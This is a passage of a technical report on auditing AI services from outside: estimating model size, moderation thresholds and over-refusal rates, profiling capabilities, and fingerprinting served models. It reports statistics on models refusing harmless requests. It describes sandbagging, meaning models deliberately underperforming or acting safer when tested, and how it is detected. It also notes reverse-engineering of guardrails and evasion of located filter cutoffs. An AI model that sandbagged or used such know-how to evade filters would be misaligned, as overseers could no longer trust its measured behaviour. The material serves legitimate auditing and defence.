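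This test requires the operator to let users switch reasoning off, since a model that reasons before answering might predict more words correctly than its size alone would allow. Nikolić had to leave out several well-known models because their reasoning couldn't be switched off. Li's questions don't have this limitation. Nikolić also doesn't claim that the test works if an operator deliberately trains a model to forget famous texts, which would make the model look smaller.

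### Where the two knowledge tests disagree

Nikolić compared the two sets of results and found large differences. For OpenAI's GPT Mini, Nikolić gives a lower bound of 12 billion parameters, while Li estimated 137 billion. The lower bound doesn't contradict Li's estimate, but Nikolić's estimate before halving was about 21 billion, which is below Li's threefold interval, starting at about 46 billion. If GPT Mini is a mixture-of-experts model, that could explain much of the gap, because Nikolić's formula underestimated the size of nearly all the open models of that type.

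The tests also give conflicting results on whether Anthropic's small model grew. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate fell by more than half, but Nikolić's lower bound rose from 35 to 49 billion parameters. Nikolić attributes the fall to stricter refusals, and says Li's penalty for wrong answers amplified their effect. Li has since dropped that penalty, so part of this criticism is out of date. But Li also reports that estimates for individual models change with the scoring method, even though the overall fit hardly changes. A single estimate is therefore weak evidence of a model's size, and so is a change in the estimate between two versions if the refusal policy also changed.

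### Estimates from price and speed

Before these tests existed, outsiders mostly estimated a model's size from what the service charges and how fast it answers. To generate one token, a model has to read every parameter it uses from memory. If the model runs on one processor that reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, and it generates 100 tokens a second for a single user, it can read at most 30 gigabytes per token, which is 15 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the provider stores each parameter in one byte, the limit is 30 billion parameters, and if the provider also splits the model across four such processors, the limit rises to 120 billion. Prices depend on the same unknowns, and also on the provider's profit margin and any discounts it offers to win customers.

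Li, citing the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of two or more, and says the interval for the factual questions is wider. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Li measured the interval on models of known size, while the factor of two is a minimum that depends on assumptions about the hardware. Nikolić considers price-based estimates unreliable for that reason.

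Measuring speed can still be useful alongside a knowledge test, because speed depends mainly on how many parameters a model uses for each token, while accuracy on factual questions depends on the total. If the estimate from speed is 30 billion parameters and the estimate from factual questions is 600 billion, the model is probably a mixture of experts.

### Which test to run first

The costs below use each paper's own figures or the assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

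| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit bias with log probabilities (Carlini and colleagues) | Both options in the same query | Hidden dimension | None on five OpenAI models | $1 to $800 |
| NightVision, both phases | One log probability per token, response time | Hidden dimension, layers, parameters | About 40%, 25% and 65% | About $400,000 |
| NightVision, timing only | Response time, known hidden dimension | Layers, parameters | About 50% above 3 billion parameters | About $10 |
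| Factual questions (Li) | Text | Total parameters | Threefold each way (90% interval) | 1,311 questions, plus grading |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Text, with reasoning off | Lower bound on total parameters | Bounds at 11% to 86% of stated size | A few dollars |
| Price and speed | Price list, response speed | Mainly parameters used per token | Twofold or more | Almost nothing |

An assessor should first check whether the API accepts a logit bias in the same query that returns log probabilities. If it does, the 2024 method will probably find the exact hidden dimension for less than $1,000, and the operator should fix that vulnerability before addressing the less precise methods.

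If it doesn't, the factual questions are the best first test. They work on any interface that returns text, cost little and estimate the total number of parameters directly. The famous texts provide a cheap check, since a lower bound far above Li's interval would mean that at least one test had failed. An assessor who works for the operator knows the true size and can compare each result with it. If the factual questions give roughly the right answer, further restrictions on log probabilities won't keep the model's approximate size secret.

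The full NightVision attack is rarely worth running. An operator can instead estimate its cost from the vocabulary size and hidden dimension, and compare that with what a competitor might pay for a figure that could still be wrong by half. The timing phase is cheap enough to try on the live service, which would also show how much ordinary traffic disturbs the measurements.

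## Estimating a safety threshold from outside

Unlike a model's size, a safety threshold can change in minutes, so an auditor measuring one has to check that it stayed the same during the test. People also use "threshold" to mean four different things, which need different measurements.

| What people call a threshold | Invented example | What an auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A cutoff on a filter's score | An email service blocks messages with a spam score of 0.70 or more | One number |
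| Separate cutoffs by topic | A chat service blocks text about violence at 0.60 and text about self-harm at 0.30 | One number per topic |
| A language model's tendency to refuse | The model refuses the same question 60 times out of 100 | A probability for each prompt |
| A limit on violations | The service suspends an account after five blocked messages | A count, seen once per account |

Services often combine several safeguards. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's filter and its language models separately, because ChatGPT appears to use both. If a filter blocks 10% of messages and the model refuses 20% of the rest, 28% of messages fail, and users can't tell whether the filter or the model was responsible. An authorised auditor should ask for separate access to each.

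The limit on violations makes the others harder to study. Messages near the cutoff are the most informative, and the filter blocks about half of them. Testing 100 of them would produce about 50 blocks, enough to suspend ten accounts in the example above. An auditor therefore needs a test account that is exempt from the limit.

Milder penalties can distort a test without the auditor noticing. In the Twitter data that Le Merrer and colleagues collected, 41,071 profiles were missing from suggestions, 23,219 from search results, and 3,681 had hidden tweets. Nearly all the profiles with hidden tweets were also missing from suggestions and search results, which fits a policy of escalating penalties. But the data are a single snapshot, so they can't show how many violations led to each penalty.

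### Fitting a curve to uncertain answers

A fixed cutoff on a known scale is easy to find. Anyone who has both scores and decisions needs no further queries, because the cutoff lies between the highest score the filter allowed and the lowest it blocked. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* to recover cutoffs that an earlier study of hate-speech detectors had used but not stated. An auditor who knows the test messages' scores but sees only the filter's decisions can use bisection, which takes seven queries to come within 0.01.

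Bisection is unreliable if the filter sometimes blocks a message and sometimes allows it. The auditor can instead fit a curve to the share of messages blocked at each score:

p(block) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)/w))

Here s is the message's score, t is the score at which the filter blocks half the time, and w describes how gradually the blocking rate rises with the score. The filter blocks 73% of messages at a score of t + w and 95% at t + 3w. As w approaches zero, the curve becomes a fixed cutoff at t.

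Suppose an auditor of a spam filter sends 50 messages with a score of 0.65 and 50 with a score of 0.75. The filter blocks 13 (26%) of the first group and 37 (74%) of the second. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = (s − t)/w, which is −1.05 for the first group and +1.05 for the second. The threshold t is therefore halfway between the two scores, at 0.70, and w is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048.

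The precision depends on where the auditor places the trials. Each trial contributes p(1 − p)/w² units of statistical information about t, which is largest when p is one half. So n trials near the threshold contribute about n/(4w²), and the standard error is one over the square root of that:

standard error of t ≈ 2w/√n

With w = 0.05 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.01, so a 95% interval extends about 0.02 either way. If the auditor placed all 100 trials at t + 3w, the standard error would be more than twice as large, even with w already known. Trials exactly at t give no information about w, so it's best to put some on each side of t.

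The same method works for a fraud monitor, a malware scanner or an industrial alarm, as long as the tester knows each test case's score.

### How the estimate can go wrong

An outside auditor often doesn't have the filter's scores and has to grade the messages by hand or with another classifier. Suppose the filter has a fixed cutoff of 0.70, but the auditor's grades differ from its scores by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.08. The results will fit a curve with w at about 0.047, which makes the filter look random even though it always treats the same message the same way. The auditor could detect this mistake by sending some messages several times, because each message would get the same answer every time.

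A consistent difference between the scales is harder to notice. If the filter's scores are all 0.10 higher than the auditor's grades, the auditor will estimate the cutoff at 0.60 when the operator has set it to 0.70. That estimate still predicts what the filter will do with other messages graded the same way.

Wording can also change a message's score without changing how harmful it is. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested commercial moderation services with pairs of neutral sentences that differed only in the social group they mentioned. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. A threshold estimated from messages about one group may therefore be wrong for messages about another.

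The operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) also affect how often a language model refuses requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) compared three system prompts on models that accept audio. The prompt that stressed safety generally raised refusal rates, the one that stressed helpfulness tended to lower them, and the one that asked for scrutiny had different effects on different models. An auditor should therefore record the system prompt with each result.

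The threshold may also change during the test. Dai and colleagues asked language models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, and each round took about ten days. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for one group of articles about Israel rose from 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate filter showed the same rise. In the spam example, if the operator lowered the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.60 halfway through a balanced test, the fitted threshold would be about 0.65, a value the operator never used. The auditor can guard against this by sending the same few messages every day and starting again if the answers shift.

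Random variation can look like a change of policy, so those daily messages need to be repeated. When refusals of articles on abortion rose in September 2025, Dai and colleagues sent four of their prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Article | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

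GPT-4.1 had not refused the article on anti-abortion movements in earlier rounds. At a refusal rate of 75%, a single run would show no refusal one time in four. With 100 runs, the estimated rate could be off by about 8 percentage points either way, and zero refusals would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on this subject probably did increase.

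The auditor also has to decide what counts as a refusal. In its other 12 runs on the "Abortion" article, GPT-4.1 neither openly refused nor repeated the text. The stated reason for 69.8% of all its refusals was the length of the text. That reason is doubtful, because GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

### Moving the cutoff instead of the message

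Some moderation services let customers choose the cutoff. If such a service returns only "above" or "below", an auditor can estimate a message's score by resubmitting it with different cutoffs. Finding the score to within 0.01 takes seven queries per message, or 7,000 for a test set of 1,000 messages. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows that one query per message is enough to judge how good the scores are overall.

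An auditor can estimate a spam classifier's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its scores and the truth, with spam counted as 1 and other messages as 0. For each message, the auditor picks a random cutoff T between 0 and 1 and asks whether the message's score reaches it. The auditor records a penalty of 2(1 − T) if a spam message's score falls below T, 2T if a harmless message's score reaches T, and zero otherwise. For a spam message with a hidden score of 0.70, the squared difference is 0.3², or 0.09. The penalty for that message could be anything from 0 to 0.6, but its average over all possible cutoffs is exactly 0.09.

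The randomness mostly averages out over a large test set. It adds a variance of at most 1/3 per message, so for 1,000 messages it contributes at most about 0.018 to the standard error. The extra variance can be much larger for log loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Plaud and colleagues reduce it by choosing more cutoffs near 0 and 1.

Calibration is harder to measure when the scores are hidden. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 really are spam. Plaud and colleagues split the test set into groups, give each group its own cutoff, and use the differences between neighbouring groups to estimate what happens in each range of scores. According to their bounds, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many examples, compared with 32 times when the scores are visible.

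The tests used four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and yes-or-no questions from two standard benchmarks, BoolQ and MMLU. A logit bias moved the cutoff, and the true probabilities were kept for comparison. One experiment tried to correct over- or underconfident scores with temperature scaling, which uses a single adjustable factor to make all the scores more or less extreme. With 1,024 questions and one query each, it achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. A method that recovered the logits first needed about five or six queries per question to do as well.

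The method works only for decisions with two outcomes, and the auditor has to control the cutoff. With a language model, controlling the cutoff requires a logit bias, which only some APIs offer. The method could also help a company check a moderation service it has bought, if the service lets customers set the cutoff. It can't find a cutoff that the operator has fixed and hidden. Finding one still requires bisection or a fitted curve.

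### Audits of commercial moderation services

Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. Their test sets contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for Civil Comments, where the hate speech is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated texts where it is more indirect.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
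|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's 33.2% may be a misprint. The paper also reports 70.3% accuracy for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

Some of these errors come from the cutoff, not the scores. On ToxiGen, Perspective gave a random hateful text a higher score than a random harmless one 82.9% of the time, but its decisions were only 61.6% accurate. A lower cutoff would have caught more of the hateful texts but added some false alarms. Customers choose these cutoffs themselves, and Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give them better guidance.

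A cutoff that works well on average can still work badly for one group. Becker and colleagues retested several detectors in 2026, choosing each cutoff to maximise F1, a measure that combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. For texts about gay people, Perspective then flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags were wrong. In one of the harmless texts, the writer said they were glad to be gay. The original study's results did not show this problem, so Becker and colleagues attributed it to their own "optimal" cutoffs. They also found that F1 fell steeply on either side of the best cutoff for Perspective and OpenAI's newer filter, but hardly changed over a wide range of cutoffs for some other detectors.

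Performance also varies by topic. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on 27 categories of content based on the EU's AI Act. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored between 0 and 0.655 depending on the category, and OpenAI's newer filter between 0 and 0.523. OpenAI probably didn't design its filter for these categories, so the low scores don't show that it fails at its intended job. Because results vary so much between categories, an auditor should test each topic an operator cares about. An auditor who sees only the filter's decisions can't tell whether a weak result comes from a badly placed cutoff or from inaccurate scoring of the content.

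The filter's definition of a topic may also be broader than its users' definition. In the test by Dai and colleagues, violence accounted for 81.5% of the Wikipedia content that OpenAI's filter flagged. The passages flagged for violence included one about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Language models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

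Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured this in 21 open models, along with how often each model produced harmful content when a prompt invited it. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, whose prompts include many harmless requests that look risky.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful content produced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
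| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they produced harmful content. If the models differed only in strictness, those that refused more harmless requests would have produced less harmful content, so some models are better at telling the requests apart. An operator who makes one model stricter may still face a trade-off. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

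A model's measured over-refusal rate depends on the test set. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD, which contains ordinary prompts based on Wikipedia. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models to classify the answers. The two sets of classifications matched closely for over-refusal but often differed on which answers were harmful, so the figures for harmful content are less certain.

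Rates for commercial models can be much lower. On the Wikipedia articles, refusal rates in September 2025 were 1.2% for GPT-5, 3.9% for GPT-4.1, and 2.5% for DeepSeek's model in English. But DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of the articles on subjects politically sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes Anthropic's own refusal rates for harmless requests as 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

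A model with a 0.23% refusal rate would refuse about one of 400 harmless prompts. An auditor needs about 6,800 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.23% and 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level. Opus 4.5's refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so an auditor could learn more from a smaller set of harmless questions on those subjects.

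### What a located threshold costs in safety

A filter's measured error rate holds only if future messages resemble the test set. Suppose the spam filter misses 50 of 1,000 test messages, or 5%. Now suppose the senders of 200 of those messages learn the cutoff and adapt, so that half of their messages get through. The filter then misses 100 of those 200 and about 40 of the other 800. Its miss rate rises to 14%, although the operator hasn't changed anything.

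*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports reproducing the rules of three commercial systems' safety filters with over 92% agreement, for less than $85 in API costs.

An operator can allow for this by making the filter stricter than the test results alone require, but that blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had chosen "a wider safety margin" for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills, and that the model's filters would still block some harmless uses. These filters caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were more likely to block a request than Opus 5's.

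The operator needs a second error rate to decide how wide the margin should be, measured with authorised testers who know the cutoff and write their messages with it in mind. In the spam example, that rate is 50% for the senders who adapt, which can't be inferred from the 5% measured on the ordinary test set.

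## Profiling capabilities and recognising which model is served

A capability profile records a model's success rates on many kinds of task, such as translating contracts, solving equations and repairing software, whereas a filter's miss rate measures one system on only one kind. To build a profile, an assessor chooses the kinds of task, draws a random sample of each, grades the model's answers and reports each success rate with an uncertainty interval.

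### One cell of the profile

Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 sampled equations. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true rate probably lies between 61% and 79%. If a second model solves 75 of another 100, the assessor can't tell which is better, because a gap of up to about 12 points could be due to chance.

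The formula assumes independent tasks. If the 100 equations are really 20 equations with five sets of numbers each, and the model gets all five versions right or all five wrong, the sample gives only as much information as 20 independent tasks, and the interval runs from 50% to 90%. Even with independent tasks, each 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in twenty, so a profile with 20 independent cells has a 64% chance of at least one miss.

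The task families should measure different things, and families with different names can still overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Results on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little. Models that did well on them tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, because they refused those too. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no such trade-off among 21 open models, so it may depend on the models and the test set. Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation between models in the eight-benchmark study. An average over all eight benchmarks would count strictness several times and hide how often strict models refuse harmless requests.

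### Choosing questions that separate models

Many test questions are wasted on any given model, because it would almost certainly get them right or almost certainly get them wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model an ability θ:

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the same curve that described a filter with uncertain answers, with ability in place of the message's score. A question contributes a²p(1 − p) units of information about the ability, which is again highest when both results are equally likely. Here are three questions for a model with an ability of 1, on a scale where models' abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

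| Question | a | b | Chance of a correct answer | Information | Such questions needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched, sharp | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| Well matched, ordinary | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| Far too easy | 1 | −2 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |

An adaptive test starts by assuming the model has average ability, asks the most informative question, updates the estimate and repeats. According to *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), the test usually ends when the estimate's standard error falls below a preset limit. The most informative questions depend heavily on the model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that those in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, changed from very easy to very difficult during a single training run.

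In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported that, after calibrating their questions on more than 3,000 models, they needed an average of 41 questions instead of HellaSwag's 5,600. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report estimating scores on several safety benchmarks from about ten questions each, which cut the cost by 97–99%.

Most of that saving comes from asking fewer questions, though, which any short test does. On HellaSwag, the 41 chosen questions predicted a model's percentage of correct answers with an average error of 2.0 points, against 2.4 points for 100 questions picked at random. On the safety benchmarks, ten chosen questions gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. If a random sample's error shrinks with the square root of its size, ten chosen questions are worth about 15 to 23 random ones. With 50 questions, random samples did at least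 as well as chosen ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

Adaptive testing has a clearer advantage when percentage scores don't reflect the differences an assessor cares about. Li and colleagues describe two models that both got 83.3% of a benchmark right but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first succeeded on harder questions. An assessor worried about the most difficult dangerous tasks would be more concerned about the first model.

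*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) found more modest results in a deployed system, using 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent. Each run took about three hours and had up to 519 questions. After 200 questions, the best adaptive method came within about one percentage point of the full score on average. Random sampling was off by 1.8 points, and a fixed set of 200 questions spread evenly across difficulty levels was off by 1.4. She and Lin deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to run.

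Adaptive tests have other drawbacks, which Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers. The tester has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, and different models get different questions, which makes the results harder to compare and reproduce. The method also relies on answers from earlier models. Ling and colleagues note that random sampling can do about as well when a new model is much stronger than those. When Li and colleagues calibrated questions from a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that calibrated questions may not exist for new or safety-critical tasks.

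An operator should still expect outsiders to be able to build a usable profile of a model's capabilities. Testing 20 task families with 50 questions each takes only 1,000 queries, and many public benchmarks have published results to calibrate against.

### What an outside profile misses

The interval of 61% to 79% covers only sampling error in the model's performance under the assessor's conditions. The model may be able to do more, so an outside profile is normally a lower bound on ability. But the profile would be too high if the model had memorised the test questions in training.

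Refusals are the easiest cause to spot if the assessor records them separately from wrong answers. Suppose the 100 equations had been chemistry questions, with 70 correct answers, 20 refusals and 10 errors. The success rate is 70%, but it would be about 88% if the model answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, and 90% if it answered them all correctly. For heavily safety-tuned models, the gap can reach tens of percentage points, as it did on Li's factual questions.

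When prompting is weak, results change with the wording. If one set of instructions gives 70% and another gives 82% on the same tasks, the model's ability is probably nearer 82%. But reporting the best of thirty wordings will overstate that ability, so the assessor should choose the wording on one sample of tasks and measure on a fresh one. Testing every wording on every task takes many queries. Ling and colleagues describe a method, PromptEval, that tests only some of the combinations and predicts the rest.

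A model that lacks a tool fails mostly on the tasks that need it. Without a calculator, a model might multiply three-digit numbers almost perfectly but fail on nearly all twelve-digit ones. The agent that She and Lin studied looks up data with tools before it answers, so testing its language model alone would reveal little about the agent's performance. Outsiders who connect a model to their own tools may also get more from it than the operator's basic tests suggest.

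The hardest cause to detect is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could because it recognises a test. Someone who fakes a low exam score often gets easy questions wrong and hard ones right. A model with an ability of 1 that answers an easy question (b = −2) and a hard one (b = 3), both with a = 1, has an 84% chance of getting only the easy one right and a 0.6% chance of getting only the hard one right. Both patterns score one out of two, but the second is about 150 times less likely. A "person-fit" statistic adds up such evidence over the whole test.

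Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible during a test of harmful requests. Some instructions applied to every question, and others applied only to one category of harm or only when a certain phrase appeared.

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Caught by person-fit | Caught by person-fit or a comparison with past ability |
|---|---|---|
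| One category of harm | 90% | 94–97% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% | 94–97% |
| Every question | 35% | 94–97% |

A model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a different ability, so the auditor needs an earlier measurement for comparison. The typical shift in these cases was 1.69 units on the ability scale. For a question with a discrimination of 1, that would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%.

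These results apply more to models that hide bad behaviour than to models that hide skill, because the instructed models pretended to be safer than they were. They were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the test might be harder to catch. The person-fit test had a false-alarm rate of 10%. If one model in 100 underperformed on selected questions, only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

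### From a profile to a name

A detailed enough profile identifies the model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared 8,911 pairs of models, and a 40-question test from at least one of the eight benchmarks could tell the two models apart in 99.5% of the pairs. The models in each of the other 41 pairs had similar abilities but typically answered about a thousand questions differently. When the researchers queried 16 services again with 500 selected questions each, they matched 13 of 14 distinct models to earlier records.

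LLMmap, a more specialised fingerprinting tool published by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese in 2025, sends a fixed set of handwritten questions and uses a classifier to match the answers to a known model. Li reports that it is over 95% accurate across 42 model versions. It is designed to ignore small differences, since the same model may run with different instructions in different products. But a fixed question set is easy to recognise, and a dishonest reseller could forward only those questions to the genuine model.

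A customer who has been told which model a service runs needs a different test, which compares the service with a trusted copy of that model. Suppose both receive the prompt "Name a colour" ten times, and the trusted copy answers "red" seven times but the service only once. If both were the same model, every way of splitting the twenty answers into two groups of ten would be equally likely. A random split produces a gap this large only about 2% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) applied this method, called two-sample testing, to longer answers and many prompts. According to Li, about ten samples per prompt were enough to show that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models answered differently from Meta's published weights.

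Those 11 services weren't necessarily cheating. The test reacts to any change in the distribution of answers, and a provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or used different software. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the test on five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. It detected all 60 substitutions but also raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials with the genuine model. LLMmap detected 46 substitutions and raised 19 false alarms. Fang and colleagues adapted the rival methods to this task themselves, so the comparison may favour their own method.

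### Fingerprints at the edge of a model's knowledge

The method uses facts that a model can barely recall. Nearly every model can give the year the First World War began, and no model can reliably give the opening year of a village library. The useful facts fall between these two, where one model always gives the same answer, right or wrong, and others usually give a different one. If a bridge opened in 1928 and a model always says 1931, that error makes the model easier to recognise than a correct answer would.

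Fang and colleagues tested how often four models repeated their own answers and how often they matched one another's. On facts at the edge of its knowledge, each model repeated its earlier answer 84–93% of the time, while the other three gave that answer 44–79% of the time. On common facts, the others matched it 78–96% of the time, so those questions do little to distinguish the models. On very obscure facts, the models contradicted their own earlier answers more than half the time.

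To prepare a test, an auditor has the official model propose numerical facts, keeps those it answers consistently, and asks them all again to measure how often its answers still change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 3 of 224 did. Because an estimate based on so few mismatches is imprecise, the auditor takes 4.4%, the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, as the highest plausible rate. The suspect service then answers the same 224 questions. Even at that rate, a genuine copy would give 16 or more mismatches less than 5% of the time, so the auditor flags the service if it reaches 16, or about 7%.

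In tests on 16 commercial services, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 cases where a cheaper model, or one in the same price tier, replaced the expected one. They also detected all 60 in the comparison with changed settings. Across these tests and a later set with newer models, they had no false alarms in 74 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. An audit cost at most $0.67, for GPT-6 Astra, and preparing the questions cost a little over a dollar per model.

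Fang and colleagues then audited resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. Of 28 services on six platforms, they flagged seven because their answers differed from the official model's, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models. The mismatch rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 13.4% and 43.8% on two platforms, and between 2.2% and 5.4% on the other four. Some resellers offered the same model at two prices. For Claude Opus 4.6, they flagged the cheaper option on five of seven platforms but the more expensive one on only one. Price therefore seems to be connected with substitution, though a flag doesn't show why the answers differ.

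A reseller can make detection harder by substituting another model for only some requests. In simulations, two rounds of questions detected the substitution 95% of the time when the reseller diverted 15–34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models, or 22–55% to a model of similar quality. Below those shares, a customer would need more rounds to reach that rate.

### How many queries an identification needs

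Not every question helps to tell two groups of models apart. Helm and colleagues' formula, mentioned earlier for classes that differ in one respect, comes from a more general result that they call the discriminative factorization. It writes the squared difference between the answers of two models, f and g, to a query q as a sum:

difference = α₁(q) × φ₁(f, g) + … + αᵣ(q) × φᵣ(f, g)

Each term stands for one respect in which models differ, such as knowledge of politics. φ measures how far apart the two models are in that respect, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the query reveals that difference. When models differ in r respects, the formula for the number of random queries becomes ln(δ/(2r)) / ln ρ, where δ is still the accepted chance of failure and ρ is now the largest share of queries that are useless for any one respect. In the earlier example with 90% useless queries, the number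 rises from 36 to 46 with three respects.

The assessor can estimate r in much the same way as an outsider estimates a hidden dimension. They send trial queries to the known models, make a table of how much each pair differs on each query, and look for the drop in the table's singular values. The same calculation shows which queries help tell the models apart. Helm and colleagues showed that the choice of queries matters, using 100 versions of a small language model, half of which had extra training that included questions about politics. Five queries about politics separated the two halves much better than five on unrelated subjects, although the unrelated queries still did better than chance.

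### Border inputs

A customer who has already tested a service cares less about the model's name than about whether the service has changed. Checking this requires a test that is sensitive to tiny changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads only the first token of each answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely.

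Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

At a temperature of 0.01 and with g = 0, the model picks each token half the time. If an update to the weights raises g by 0.05, the probability of the first token rises to 99.3%. At the normal temperature of 1, the same update would raise it only from 50% to 51.2%. If the first token were already clearly favoured, say with g = 2, the low-temperature answer would be the same before and after the update.

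Each answer gives p(1 − p)/T² units of information about a change in g. The same kind of formula applies to a filter's threshold or a test question.

| Temperature | Information with a tie (g = 0) | Information with a clear favourite (g = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | practically none |

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of tokens. If the top tokens are tied, the information from each answer grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, for almost any direction in which the weights might change. If one token leads, the information falls to zero. The proof doesn't depend on the particular weights, so the questioner needs no inside knowledge of the model.

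Exact ties between logits occur because computers round them. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two close logits often round to the same number. Servers also process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the order of the arithmetic and can change which of two nearly tied logits is higher. As a result, many services give varying answers to some prompts even at a temperature of zero.

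The questioner finds border inputs by sending very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. On most of the commercial services Chauvin and colleagues tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The questioner then samples each of five border inputs 50 times to record its usual mix of answers. For each later check, the questioner sends the same five prompts three times each, 15 requests in all, and compares the answers with the record.

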